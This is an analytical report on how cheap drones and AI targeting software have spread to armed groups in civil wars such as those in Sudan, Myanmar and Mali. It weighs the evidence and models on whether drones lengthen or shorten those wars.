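# Cheap drones and AI targeting in long civil wars: spread, effect on how long wars last, and controls

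## The drones, the software and how civil wars end

The first confirmed drone strike in Africa came on 23 June 2011, when a United States drone attacked a convoy carrying two leaders of the Somali group al-Shabaab. Armed drones were then expensive, and few organisations other than states could run them. By about 2025, non-state armed groups (organised armed forces outside the military of any recognised government) in nine African countries had acquired and used drones, according to the Africa Center for Strategic Studies' *Military Drone Proliferation Marks Destabilizing Shift in Africa’s Armed Conflicts*.

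These groups range from jihadists in the Sahel, who drop home-made bombs from small drones, to Sudan's Rapid Support Forces, which have Chinese drones that carry missiles. Some newer drones carry software that follows a target, and some armies use software on the ground to find targets. Analysts disagree about whether any of this makes civil wars longer. Some think cheap air power keeps the weaker side fighting and prevents either side from winning. Others think drones mostly change how people die in a war, while foreign backing, terrain and politics determine when it ends.

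### Four kinds of drone

Drones have no universal classification, as Sarah Grand-Clément and Theò Bajon point out in *Uncrewed Aerial Systems*, a primer from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. The US military sorts them by weight, altitude and speed, and the UN's arms register sorts them by type of wing. For a civil war, it is more useful to sort them by price, range and how long their crews must train. *Moving Targets*, a 2025 article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, covers the cheaper kinds. The Africa Center for Strategic Studies describes the large military ones, as does *The war from the sky*, a 2025 study of Myanmar by ACLED, a research group that logs political violence worldwide.

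| Kind | Rough price | Reach | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera quadcopter | Under $2,500 for a top 2025 consumer model | Over 30 km from the operator | Little |
| FPV (first-person view) drone | Under $500 to assemble | About 20 km | Long practice in manual flying |
| One-way attack drone (long-range type) | About $35,000 | Over 1,200 km | Little piloting, much route planning |
| MALE (medium-altitude, long-endurance) drone | Millions of dollars | Hundreds of kilometres, with 12 to 40 hours in the air | Months, for a whole crew |

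The camera quadcopter is a consumer product that a beginner can use at once, because it hovers by itself, even in wind, and sends back steady video. The Chinese company DJI holds about 70 percent of the world market. Soldiers in Ukraine use its folding models to scout, correct artillery fire and drop small grenades. Resistance groups in Myanmar have used photography drones and heavier farm drones for the same purposes. Groups under blockade can pay much more than the shop price. An expert told ACLED that a farm drone in Myanmar cost the equivalent of $3,000 in 2023 and around $6,250 by 2025, after China had closed some border crossings, official sales had dried up and the currency had fallen.

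FPV drones developed from racing drones. The pilot wears goggles that show the view from the drone's camera and steers by hand, often straight into the target. The drone lacks the sensors that steady a camera quadcopter, which makes it cheaper but much harder to fly. Front-line operators interviewed for a March 2025 study by the Washington think tank CSIS, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, said that most FPV missions succeed only 10 to 15 percent of the time, and that even highly skilled pilots typically reach 30 to 50 percent. At a 10 to 15 percent success rate, $500 drones cost about $3,300 to $5,000 per successful mission, not including the pilot's training.

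A one-way attack drone destroys itself on its target. An FPV drone that hits a truck does that too, but the term usually refers to larger, longer-range aircraft and to loitering munitions, which circle an area before they strike. The best-known model, the Iranian-designed Shahed-136, flies at only 120 miles an hour and carries a 45-kilogram warhead. Defenders can stop one fairly easily, but stopping hundreds is expensive because even a shoulder-fired Stinger missile costs $480,000. Myanmar's army has improvised a small drone with a wing shape similar to the Shahed's that carries 2 kilograms.

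MALE drones are the closest of the four types to an ordinary warplane, since they fire missiles or drop guided bombs and then fly home. The Turkish Bayraktar TB2, the most popular combat drone in Africa, typically comes as a package of six aircraft with ground control stations and video terminals. The cost of such systems and the training they require long kept rebels from acquiring them. But the Rapid Support Forces, which have no air force, have acquired Chinese CH-4 MALE drones, according to the Africa Center for Strategic Studies. A foreign sponsor can provide money and training that a non-state armed group could not obtain alone.

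### From remote control to autonomous engagement

"Autonomy" can mean that a drone navigates by itself or that it chooses what to attack. UNIDIR's primer separates the two meanings, which matters because software took over much of the flying well before it chose any targets. Autonomy can be divided into levels, each of which gives the machine one more task.

In remote piloting, the lowest step, a person controls everything over a radio link. In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. People steered every machine from a distance. The link is vulnerable to jamming, which is radio interference that cuts a drone off from its operator or from satellite positioning. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that jamming makes most such machines fall or drift off course.

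A drone on a preset route flies itself between points that its crew loaded before launch. This works well against fixed targets such as oil refineries, but it still requires people. The operator of one Ukrainian long-range drone told CSIS that analysts prepare a minute-by-minute plan of 15 to 20 pages for each mission. That drone flies parts of its route alone, and its operator mostly handles the final approach.

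Terminal guidance is software that steers a drone over the last stretch of its flight. The pilot still chooses the target and marks it on the video feed. The software then follows the marked object in the camera image and steers towards it, even if the radio link is lost. This greatly shortens training, and Ukrainian soldiers learn to use such functions in between 30 minutes and a day. But the guidance can fail. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3, a loitering munition, locked on to an armoured vehicle, veered away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

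Automatic target recognition software scans the drone's image for anything of interest, classifies what it finds as a vehicle, a person or a building, and tracks it. The American company Skydio first developed its tracking software for consumer drones that filmed athletes, and later adapted it for military use. Skydio has shipped about 1,000 drones to Ukraine, where troops use them mainly to find and follow equipment. Target recognition does not fire weapons by itself, and inflatable tanks and camouflage still cause errors.

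Autonomous engagement, the top step, means that the machine selects and strikes a target with no person choosing it. The US Defense Department similarly defines an autonomous weapon as a system that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Sources disagree about whether this step has been reached. CSIS found in March 2025 that full autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield in Ukraine. A few months later, *Moving Targets* listed a Ukrainian manufacturer whose systems can find, select and engage targets without a person. Both can be true, since CSIS was describing use and *Moving Targets* capability. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a drone programmer in Ukraine's National Guard said "We're not at full independent 'killer robot' level," but described tracking and terminal guidance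 as things soldiers already have. The best-known report of an autonomous attack comes from Libya, and it is contested.

The gap between the upper steps can be very small. A drone with both target recognition and terminal guidance can engage autonomously unless its software waits for a person to confirm, and wreckage or strike footage will often not show whether it did. Nearly all the documented examples come from Ukraine, where two states with large arms industries are at war, and there is much less evidence from civil wars.

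The ladder leaves out targeting tools, which run on computers away from the drone and help people find or rank targets. One Ukrainian company's system transcribes intercepted Russian calls, sorts thousands of chat messages a day and puts the reported positions on a shared map. Drone crews then send drones to check them. The company's founder is the only source for the estimate that the system saves 99 percent of the human labour. The drones used with such a system may be ordinary hand-flown quadcopters, so a force can rely heavily on AI even if all its drones are on the ladder's lowest step.

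### Three wars and their parties

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) counts a conflict as state-based when at least one side is the government of a state and the fighting kills at least 25 people in a year. Deaths in Sudan, Myanmar and Libya have far exceeded that threshold. In each country, government forces have fought non-state armed groups, and foreign states have supplied drones or drone parts.

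Sudan's war began in April 2023 between two generals who had been running the country together. Abdel Fattah al-Burhan leads the Sudanese Armed Forces (SAF), the state's army. Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti, leads the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary that grew out of the Janjaweed militias of Darfur and fought for the government for years. The RSF has been a non-state armed group since the two generals split. In February 2025 it formed a coalition called Ta'sis with a faction of the Sudan People's Liberation Movement-North, an older rebel movement, and signed a charter for a rival administration, according to OHCHR's *Human Rights Situation in the Sudan*. ACLED's *How do escalating tensions in the Middle East affect the Sudan conflict?* (2026) reports that Egypt, Russia, Iran and Turkey have supplied drone technology to the SAF and that the United Arab Emirates has supplied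 the RSF. New Lines' *Drones Are Reshaping Sudan’s Civil War* treats these supplies as allegations. In April 2026 ACLED judged that neither side was close to a decisive victory.

Myanmar's military overthrew an elected government in 2021. China and Russia have helped it with training and equipment. Hundreds of non-state armed groups, with no single command, are fighting it. Some are ethnic armed organisations, such as the Kachin and Karen forces, many of which run their own weapons factories. Others formed in response to the coup and had to improvise weapons or borrow them from the older groups. By July 2025 the fighting had killed at least 80,000 people. The resistance has no aircraft except drones, while the military also has jets and helicopters and began investing heavily in drones only in 2024.

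In Libya's war of 2019–2020, the Government of National Accord (GNA), the UN-recognised government in Tripoli, fought Khalifa Haftar's Libyan National Army (LNA), which held the east. The LNA was a non-state armed group, but it had its own drones and the backing of Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The GNA had Turkish TB2 drones. Haftar's attack on Tripoli failed in 2020, but the GNA was too weak to retake the east, and the country has stayed divided.

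### Counting strikes and counting deaths

Much of the evidence on these wars comes as totals that measure different things. ACLED (2026) counts all air strikes on one place, on one day, between the same parties as one strike event. A "place" may be a whole city or, where ACLED has divided the city up, a single neighbourhood, so strikes on five neighbourhoods in one day can count as one event or five. ACLED puts drone strikes in the same category as strikes by crewed aircraft, and interceptions in a different one. Analysts separate drones from crewed aircraft by searching the written notes.

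Another of these rules matters for studying how wars end, because it leaves drone strikes made during ground fights out of the strike total. ACLED records the whole episode as a battle instead. It counted more than 2,100 drone strike events by Myanmar's resistance between December 2021 and mid-2025, but that figure omits drones that supported an assault, which is the use most likely to decide who takes a town. Strike events are a fair guide to how widely and how often drones hit targets away from the fighting, but they show little about what drones do in battle.

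The UN human rights office (OHCHR) counts only civilian deaths. It checks each report against several independent sources and includes a death when it has "reasonable grounds to believe" the account. Many deaths don't meet this standard because phone and internet networks go down, witnesses fear reprisals, and after some strikes nobody can tell dead fighters from dead civilians.

The two bodies' figures are therefore not comparable. ACLED recorded 515 drone strikes in Sudan in 2025, which killed at least 2,670 fighters and civilians. For January to October 2026, the UN confirmed more than 2,230 civilian deaths in the war, over 1,630 of them from drones, according to the press release in allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026). The lower UN figure for drone deaths is not evidence of a decline, because the two counts cover different periods and different victims. Both organisations say the true toll is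 probably higher.

### Three ways for a war to end

A civil war ends when the government wins, when the rebels win or when the two sides settle. Give each route an ending rate, meaning the yearly chance that the war ends that way. If the rates hold steady, the expected length of the war in years is one divided by their sum:

expected length = 1 / (government victory + rebel victory + settlement)

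A war with a one-in-four chance of ending each year lasts four years on average, just as it takes six throws on average to roll a six. The chance that the war ends by a particular route is that route's rate divided by the sum of the rates for all routes. The numbers below are invented.

| Case | Government victory | Rebel victory | Settlement | Sum | Expected length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 4 years |
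| Both victory rates halve | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.10 | 0.175 | 5.7 years |
| Settlement halves as well | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.125 | 8 years |
| Only rebel victory rises | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 2.9 years |
| Rebels gain what the government loses | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 4 years |

If drones increase an attacker's losses, whichever side attacks, both sides' victory rates halve and the war lengthens from 4 years to 5.7. If the stalemate also persuades each side that it can hold out, so that neither bargains, the war lasts 8 years. If drones help only the rebels, and help them win, the war shortens to 2.9 years. In the last row, drones change the likely winner but not the length of the war.

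Evidence that drones saved a rebel army from defeat does not by itself show that they lengthened the war. It shows that the rate of government victory fell, and the war gets longer only if the combined rate of rebel victory and settlement does not rise by as much.

In real wars these rates change over time and affect one another. In Ethiopia's war of 2020–2022 the government, with a fleet of imported drones, drove back the Tigrayan forces and surrounded their capital, and the war then ended in a negotiated ceasefire. Military success there made a settlement more likely. At the starting rates in the table, about one war in ten would run past eight years by chance, with no change in weapons, so the length of a single war is weak evidence of what drones did to it. The wars in Sudan and Myanmar have not ended, so the evidence from them has to come from the separate rates: whether drones broke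 an offensive, kept a besieged garrison alive, or made commanders more or less willing to talk.

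## The view that cheap drones prolong civil wars

The claim that drones prolong civil wars comes mostly from policy analysts and commentators who write about Sudan and Libya. Its fullest statement is *How Drone Warfare Prolongs Conflicts in South-West Asia and North Africa*, published by Arab Center Washington DC in mid-2026. It argues that a weaker side with enough drones can outlast a stronger one, because it can do enough damage "to ensure there will be no decisive winner" and turn the war into one of attrition.

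Other writers focus more on who supplies the drones. Zaidan argues in *How Sudan Became a Laboratory for Drone Warfare, Thanks to Abu Dhabi* (2026) that the United Arab Emirates "is prolonging Sudan's war" by giving the RSF advanced drone technology. The UAE denies supplying the RSF. Andreas Krieg, who teaches security studies at King's College London, makes a similar case in Arab News' *How foreign-backed drones are fueling atrocities in Sudan and prolonging conflict* (2026). He says Abu Dhabi has made the two sides more evenly matched, resulting in "a war of attrition, a stalemate". Arab News is a Saudi newspaper, and Saudi Arabia has backed the Sudanese army, which may affect the paper's coverage of the UAE's role.

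Put together, the case has four premises:

- Drones let the weaker side halt an offensive.
- They let it strike far behind the front without holding ground there.
- They spare fighters' lives, which makes it cheaper to fight on.
- They let foreign backers supply a war while denying that they do so.

On this view, cheap drones let both sides avoid defeat without having to settle. For this view to be right, drones would have to lower the combined yearly chance that a war ends in victory or settlement.

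These writers often don't separate the effect of drones from the effect of having a rich backer. Arab News suggests that Sudan's war might have ended by now without the "steady flow of sophisticated weapons" to the RSF, but those weapons include Chinese howitzers as well as drones. Without drones to give, the RSF's backers might have sent more artillery or money. Evidence that foreign arms kept the RSF fighting therefore only partly supports the claim that drones did.

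### Halting an offensive

The Arab Center's main example is Libya, where the Tripoli government's TB2 drones helped stop Haftar's advance. The Africa Center for Strategic Studies calls these drones decisive. But Libya is a poor fit for the wider claim, because a TB2 costs $2 million to $5 million, the recognised government used the drones rather than a rebel group, and the war was over by the end of 2020.

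The Arab Center's Sudanese example has a different problem, because in it drones supported an offensive, the RSF's assault on El Fasher in October 2025. Krieg, too, credits drones and other foreign weapons with the RSF's territorial gains. If drones help attackers as well as defenders, they prolong a war only when they narrow the gap in strength between the two sides.

Long before cheap drones, James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, considered how a narrower gap affects the length of a war. In *Why Do Some Civil Wars Last So Much Longer than Others?* (2004), he studied 128 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999. A quarter lasted two years or less, and a quarter lasted at least 12. Fearon starts from the nearly tautological answer that wars last long when neither side can disarm the other, then builds a model to explain why the sides don't make a deal instead.

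In each period of war in the model, the rebels gain military dominance with some probability, which can be called *r*, and the government does so with probability *g*. Otherwise there is a stalemate, and each side decides whether to go on. If both always go on, the expected length of the war is

expected length = 1 / (r + g)

This is the ending-rate formula with the chance of settlement set to zero. With the earlier invented rates of 0.05 for rebel victory and 0.10 for government victory, the war lasts 6.7 years on average, and halving both rates doubles that to 13.3. When the sides also had a one-in-ten chance of settling each year, the same halving only raised the average from 4 years to 5.7. So failed offensives lengthen a war most when the parties have no way to settle.

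The effect of drones also depends on how strong they make the weaker side. In *It Takes Two*, Cunningham, Gleditsch and Salehyan (2009) argue that rebels strong enough to challenge the government militarily tend to fight short wars and win concessions. They attribute long wars to rebels who look weak but can survive in remote areas where the government can't defeat them. Drones could therefore lengthen a war if they save a rebel group from defeat, but shorten it if they make the group a serious threat to the government.

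Drones could also lengthen or shorten a civil war by changing how it is fought. In *Does Warfare Matter?*, Balcells and Kalyvas (2014) found that irregular wars, in which guerrillas face a regular army, last significantly longer than other civil wars. They also found that conventional wars kill more people in battle and are more likely to end in rebel victory. A militia that gains a drone force and fights for cities is moving towards conventional war, which this evidence suggests would be shorter. But if drones make it too dangerous to gather troops for an attack, both sides may scatter, and the war may become more like an irregular one. The findings do not show which effect is larger.

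### Striking deep without holding ground

The RSF lost Khartoum in March 2025. Two months later, as Zaidan recounts, its drones hit Port Sudan, the government's wartime capital, hundreds of kilometres from RSF strongholds. The attacks cut off the city's electricity and interrupted humanitarian flights. Even after losing Khartoum, the RSF could use drones to do serious damage in places its soldiers could not reach.

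Such attacks reduce what the government gains by retaking ground. When Zaidan visited Khartoum in June 2026, the city was dark at night, mostly because of damage to power infrastructure. Sudan's energy minister puts the electricity sector's losses since the start of the war at about $14 billion, though that figure includes more than drone damage. According to the Arab Center, the army intercepted only about 13 percent of drone engagements and the RSF 2.3 percent.

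But deep strikes could also end a war sooner by forcing the other side to give way. The political scientist Amy Zegart argues that drones help coerce an enemy by showing that the attacker can keep fighting for a long time. Her evidence came mostly from the United States. *The drone revolution?* extends the argument to non-state groups and treats Yemen's Houthi movement as an early case of such a group successfully coercing an intervening state.

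The prolongation argument therefore holds only if deep strikes hurt the government enough that it can't secure its territory, but not enough to make it concede. Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar position, in which rebels can prevent a government victory but can't extract concessions. Rebels have traditionally held that position by hiding in mountains, forests or borderlands. Long-range drones may let a group hold it from a distant airfield, if the group can protect the launchers and control stations there.

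### Sparing fighters

Ghanem and Hendawi (2026), in *Sudan's war becomes drone-driven tech race with civilians caught in the crossfire*, report experts' view that drones help both of Sudan's warring sides preserve dwindling manpower. The article appeared in The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, so this premise has support from media on both sides of the Gulf dispute over Sudan.

Fearon's model shows how a lower cost of fighting could keep a war going. Let *k* be what the rebels gain from each year of war, such as taxes and plunder, minus what the fighting costs them. The units are such that controlling the whole region for one year is worth 1. Let *d* be the weight that rebels put on next year's gains relative to this year's. They keep fighting if

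k ≥ −r × d / (1 − d)

The fraction d / (1 − d) is the present value of controlling the region every year from next year on. Multiplying it by *r*, the chance of winning this year, gives the largest yearly loss the rebels will bear.

If *d* is 0.9, future control is worth 9, and rebels with a 2 percent chance of winning each year will accept a net loss of up to 0.18 a year. They will stop if the war brings a net loss of 0.25 a year, but fight on if drones cut that loss to 0.15, even though their chance of winning hasn't changed. If they profit from the war, so that *k* is above zero, they will fight on even with no chance of winning.

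In this model, lower losses lengthen a war only if they lead a side to keep fighting when it would otherwise have stopped.

The closest evidence is about rebel income. Fearon identified 17 wars in which rebels relied heavily on contraband such as diamonds, opium or cocaine. Their estimated median length was 28.1 years, compared with 6.0 for the others. With other factors held constant, these wars lasted about 2.6 times as long on average. Fearon calls this evidence tentative, because it is hard to know how much a group depends on smuggling. In the model, a dollar saved by drones has the same effect as a dollar earned from diamonds, but nobody has shown that drones save rebels anywhere near as much as diamonds earn them.

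Data on war deaths give no independent support to the premise that sparing lives prolongs wars. The premise implies that less deadly wars should last longer, and in the raw data they do. The expected length is 15.1 years for a war with 500 deaths a year and 8.2 years for one with 39,000. But the relationship disappears once Fearon accounts for other factors, above all for conflicts over land between ethnic minorities and state-supported migrants, which tend to be both small and very long.

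Drones also cost money to replace, and a force can run short of drones as well as soldiers. In ACLED's *Where is Sudan's frontline moving next?* (2026), the researcher Ali Mahmoud Ali attributes a sharp fall in RSF drone strikes on El Obeid in July to stronger air defences. Losing expensive long-range drones made the campaign too costly, and the RSF sent its drones against other cities. Ali still expects "a protracted war of attrition".

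Zaidan describes a similar race between whole weapon systems, in which the army acquires a new Turkish drone, the RSF responds with a Chinese air defence system, and the army then looks for a way to destroy it. The Arab Center expects this competition to prolong the region's wars. That follows if each side catches up quickly, but if one side falls behind for long enough, the race could let the other side win.

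### Supplying a war deniably

According to the Arab Center, drones are often supplied through murky deals, which make delivery easier and let the sellers deny involvement. Deniability may matter less than this suggests. Researchers at Yale's Humanitarian Research Lab have counted dozens of long-range drones in satellite images of an RSF-held airport and publicly name the UAE as the source. Krieg attributes the UAE's freedom of action partly to deniability and partly to the country's importance in trade and finance. A backer with that much influence can keep supplying drones even when few governments believe its denials.

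Researchers have extensively studied how outside support affects the length of civil wars. An analysis of 150 conflicts between 1945 and 1999, 101 of which involved outside intervention, found that intervention tended to make wars longer. More recently, researchers have studied which kinds of support have this effect.

In *The Role of External Support in Civil War Termination*, Sawyer, Cunningham and Reed (2017) distinguish fungible support, which rebels can put to many uses, from support with a narrower purpose. Money is the clearest example of the first kind. Rebels can spend it on rifles, wages or bribes, so the government can't tell how much stronger it will make them. In the model, this uncertainty leads the government to keep fighting when it might otherwise have settled. In the data, wars were less likely to end when rebels received money and guns from abroad. Peace Science Digest's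 summary of the research, *External Support and Civil War Termination*, reports that wars were less than half as likely to end when rebels received outside money as when they received other kinds of support. Wars in which foreign troops supported the rebels tended to be shorter.

*On the Duration of Civil War* likewise found that outside military intervention on the rebels' side shortens conflict, so it matters what kind of support a drone is. Cash for commercial quadcopters can be spent on other things, and the government may not learn what the rebels bought with it until the drones appear. A missile-carrying drone that arrives with a control station and a foreign crew is closer to a troop deployment. Yale's Nathaniel Raymond thinks Colombian mercenaries probably operate some of the RSF's long-range drones. If so, this part of the RSF's support resembles the military intervention associated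 with shorter wars.

Civil wars tend to last longer when states import major conventional weapons, such as tanks and combat aircraft, and they escalate and become deadlier when rebels acquire such weapons from abroad. The argument that drones prolong civil wars usually concerns rebels' drones, but these findings suggest that the army's purchases deserve at least as much attention. Both sides in Sudan have foreign suppliers, so none of these findings leads to a simple prediction about the war as a whole.

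### Why a stalemate might not lead to a settlement

Even if all four premises hold, they do not establish that cheap drones prolong civil wars. Two sides that cannot win are losing lives and money for nothing, and both could gain from a deal. Fearon raises this objection and connects it with William Zartman, a scholar of negotiation who argued that a stalemate painful to both sides gives them a reason to settle. If drones produce such a stalemate, they might lead to talks sooner.

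Fearon's answer is that rebels may not be able to trust any deal. Governments go through weak periods, such as after an economic crash or a power struggle in the capital. A weak government would like to offer the rebels a share of power in their region. But both sides know that the government will later recover and can then take that share back, when the rebels are in no position to resume the war. The rebels therefore fight while they have the chance. In the model, the war continues year after year even though both sides would prefer some division of power and neither misjudges the other's strength.

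Drones could make this problem worse or better. If the rebels' drones depend on a foreign backer who may lose interest, the rebels are strong only while the supply lasts, so they have good reason to doubt that the government will honour a deal afterwards. But rebels who can assemble their own drones, and who keep them after an agreement, could punish a government that broke it, which on Fearon's logic should make a settlement easier to reach. The model concerns rebels who want regional autonomy, so it applies more directly to some of Myanmar's ethnic forces than to two generals who both want to rule Sudan.

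Cunningham (2006), in *Veto Players and Civil War Duration*, argues that wars also last longer when more actors must approve a settlement, because fewer agreements satisfy everyone, each party knows less about the others, and shifting alliances reward holding out. Cunningham (2012), in *The effects of veto players on conflict severity*, reports that a war with four such actors is nearly four times as likely to last thirteen years as a war with two.

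Cheap drones could increase the number of groups able to block a peace deal. An article in Lawfare argues that affordable drones make rebellion look more feasible to groups that would otherwise be too weak to try it. If some of these groups become strong enough to block a deal, wars should become harder to end. Foreign backers can also gain a veto, and Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, count six outside states involved in Sudan. This seems to be the best-supported explanation of how cheap drones could prolong wars, but it depends on small groups gaining enough power to block a settlement, and a few armed quadcopters won't always give them that.

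Some evidence also supports Zartman's side, including some in the Arab Center's own paper. In the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, Iran used drones to attack tankers and halt traffic through the Strait of Hormuz. Its large stock of drones and rockets also let it withstand continued American strikes. Iran then used this leverage to secure a memorandum of understanding with Washington on 17 June. That was a war between states, but it shows a weaker side using drones to obtain a deal within months.

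A defender of the prolongation view can reply that the pain fell on people who mattered to the decision, since higher petrol prices were a political problem for the US government. In Sudan, much of the suffering falls on people with no say in whether the war goes on. Rosemary DiCarlo, the UN's political affairs chief, said that drone strikes killed over 1,100 civilians between January and June 2026, about 80 percent of all recorded civilian deaths in that period. Commanders may tolerate such a stalemate for years if they lose few soldiers and their backers replace their drones.

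Diplomacy may also determine whether a stalemate leads to a settlement. Regan and Aydin's *Diplomacy and Other Forms of Intervention in Civil Wars* (2005) found that mediation greatly affects how long a civil war is likely to last. A long war of attrition may therefore result as much from poor mediation as from the weapons used, and a study that ignored diplomacy could wrongly attribute the war's length to drones.

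### The missing statistical test

No published statistical study appears to have measured whether drones lengthen civil wars. The research above concerns money, troops, heavier weapons and the number of parties, so it applies to drones only by analogy. *Military Technology and the Duration of Civil Conflict* (Caverley and Sechser, 2017) examines weapons technology more broadly, but it was published before the wars in Sudan and Myanmar began. *Arms Diffusion, War, and Repression* (Hariri and Wingender, 2025) introduces data on when states adopted 29 military technologies between 1816 and 2023, with armed drones as one of the broad categories. The data cover only states, so a study that relied on them alone would miss the RSF and Myanmar's resistance.

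A proper test would need the date on which each armed group first used drones, and it would have to separate cause from effect. Groups that survive for many years have more time to acquire drones, so long wars would feature more drones even if drones had no effect on their length. Backers also choose whom to arm. Drones could look less useful than they are if backers send them mainly to clients close to defeat, or more useful if backers pick clients who were likely to survive anyway.

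Without such a test, we can still compare a war with others of its type. Fearon calls a war coup-related if its leaders recently belonged to the central government or its armed forces and are fighting to control the state. Sudan's war fits that definition. Coup-related wars and popular revolutions, 22 in all, lasted a median of 2.1 years and a mean of 3. Sudan's war has lasted more than three and a half years. That is long for its type, though not extraordinarily so, and foreign money and artillery could explain the difference just as well as drones could.

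## The view that drones do not determine how long a war lasts

Some critics of the argument that drones prolong civil wars say drones rarely change the balance of power, so they can't have much effect on when a war ends. Others accept that drones can be decisive but think they can end a war sooner by helping one side win. It is hard to hold both views about the same war, but each could be right about different wars.

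### When a MALE drone gives an edge

Kurtz, Lacher and Tull (2025), in *The Myth of the Gamechanger*, make the most detailed case that drones rarely shift the military balance. Their policy brief for SWP, a German foreign policy institute, covers medium-altitude, long-endurance (MALE) drones in African wars. They find that the drones give a clear strategic edge only where the enemy lacks drones and air defences, fights in the open and has little cover. These conditions rarely occur together.

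MALE drones usually fly above the range of shoulder-fired missiles, and rebels can generally get the larger air defence systems needed to shoot them down only from a state. But the drones still have to find targets. Armies in African civil wars mostly lack satellite and signals intelligence, so their drone crews depend on the enemy showing itself. Crews can easily see a column of trucks in the desert, but guerrillas who live among civilians are harder to spot, and strikes that kill those civilians can bring the guerrillas recruits. Forests, mountains and towns also hide fighters, and even over open desert a sandstorm can temporarily block a drone's view.

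Forces under drone attack can also split into small groups and hide, which removes most of the drones' targets.

### Mali

Mali's government has fought separatists in the north and jihadists across much of the country since 2012. Its army received its first TB2 drones in late 2022 and had at least eight by early 2025, when its enemies had only small drones. It carried out 21 drone strikes in the year to September 2023 and 48 in the following year. Drone strikes caused 318 casualties, and about 60 percent of them were reportedly civilians. Kurtz and colleagues take these figures from an unpublished manuscript, so other researchers can't easily check them.

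Most of the strikes hit northern Mali, where few people live and fighters have little cover. Even there, a handful of aircraft had to search a large area for small groups that kept moving. In two years of TB2 operations, the authorities reported only one successful strike on a senior leader. French forces had earlier killed many jihadist commanders, but the groups replaced them and kept growing. Kurtz and colleagues concluded that drones were an additional weapon for Mali's army, "but no more than that".

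Later events mostly support this judgement. On 25 April 2026 the separatist Azawad Liberation Front (FLA) and JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in the region, took the northern town of Kidal, as Radio France Internationale reported in allAfrica's *Mali* (2026). The army and its Russian partners fled their base at Tessalit. Drones had helped the army capture Kidal, in one of the few battles where its enemies defended a fixed position.

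The army is also losing its near-monopoly on armed drones. Delina Goxho's *No Monopoly Left*, from the Egmont Institute (2026), describes JNIM's FPV drone attacks on soldiers in Burkina Faso, as well as Ukrainian specialists training FLA fighters. Ukraine has denied supplying the rebels with drones. According to a report from the Ivorian outlet Fratmat in allAfrica's *Mali* (2026), JNIM hit an army drone base at Sévaré with one-way attack drones in September 2026, within a day of attacking a post on the edge of the capital.

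The army has responded with far more air power. aBamako's *Offensive sur Kidal* (2026) reports that the army's spokesman counted 711 strikes by all kinds of aircraft between May and September. But in early October, La Nouvelle Tribune's *Mali : vers une offensive majeure des FAMa à Kidal* (2026) reported that the army was striking around Kidal and moving troops but had not announced an offensive to retake it.

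A Malian officer gave drones more credit in 2024, saying "it's due to them that we are still holding on." If the officer was right, drones lowered the yearly chance of a rebel victory but barely changed the chance of a government victory, which makes a war longer. Mali is therefore good evidence that drones don't win guerrilla wars, but not that they have no effect on how long those wars last.

### Chad

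Conditions in Chad suit drones much better. For two decades its rebels have had no foothold inside the country, so they attack from neighbouring states and race across open ground towards the capital, N'Djamena. Rebel columns reached the city in 2006 and 2008. In 2019 French aircraft inflicted heavy losses on a column from Libya. In 2021 another column came within 300 kilometres of the capital before ground troops stopped it, in fighting that killed President Idriss Déby.

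Chad acquired its first Turkish combat drones in 2023 and soon used them against rebel bases in Libya. The main rebel faction there scattered shortly afterwards, although attacks and arrests by Haftar's forces also contributed. In late 2024 the government decided to end France's military presence. Kurtz and colleagues take this as a sign that drones have changed the balance of power in Chad. Some observers doubt that the drones could stop a large column as French jets did, because each can fire only a few missiles before it must return to base.

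If drones deter rebels from attacking at all, no war starts, and the case does not appear in data on how long wars last. Those data could therefore understate how much drones help governments.

### Hiding and finding

Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022), in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, explain why an advantage in the air is hard to keep. Since the 1960s, sensors and guided missiles have become so good that the enemy can probably destroy whatever it can see. Aircraft and air defences therefore compete to find each other without being found. A radar reveals its position whenever it transmits. Aircraft are even harder to hide, because they have nothing to shelter behind and stand out against the sky. The side with better crews, jamming and intelligence tends to win, and an army does not get those just by buying drones.

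Calcara and colleagues predicted that drones would not favour the attacker, help the weaker side catch up or make close combat obsolete. They tested these predictions on the wars in Libya and Syria and the 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan over Nagorno-Karabakh. In Libya, the Tripoli government lost 22 of its 24 drones in about a year and a half. Its drones helped end the siege of Tripoli only after Turkey had sent air defences, jamming equipment and skilled crews.

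Azerbaijan was already stronger than Armenia when they went to war in 2020, and it won the most important battle, for the town of Shusha, without drones overhead. About 400 of its special forces marched for five days through forests and ravines to reach the town, then fought in the streets in fog that made it impossible to use drones against Armenian armour. Azerbaijan's victory is often cited as proof that drones win wars. Armenia did lose about a third of its tanks, but its troops moved in large groups, in daylight and without air defence.

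These cases show that drones work best as part of a capable army. They provide less evidence about how long wars last, because Calcara and colleagues studied military campaigns and left the wider strategic effects for later research.

### Cheap drones in large numbers

Both studies focus on MALE drones. Kurtz and colleagues explicitly leave aside whether smaller drones help weaker forces. This is a large gap because small drones are the kind that most armed groups can get. Davis (2025) argues in *Drones and the Changing Character of War* that large numbers of cheap drones have transformed warfare and made it harder to follow the old principle of concentrating forces.

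The evidence for this comes mainly from Ukraine. According to the Egmont Institute paper, drones inflict about three-quarters of Russian battlefield casualties, and Russian soldiers now advance in twos and threes. They are hiding and spreading out, much as Calcara and colleagues would expect, but soldiers who cannot gather struggle to break through a front. If small drones do this to both armies, neither gains an advantage and both find it harder to win. It is less clear that this happens in civil wars, because Ukraine's forces receive about 200,000 drones a month and no rebel group is known to have a comparable supply.

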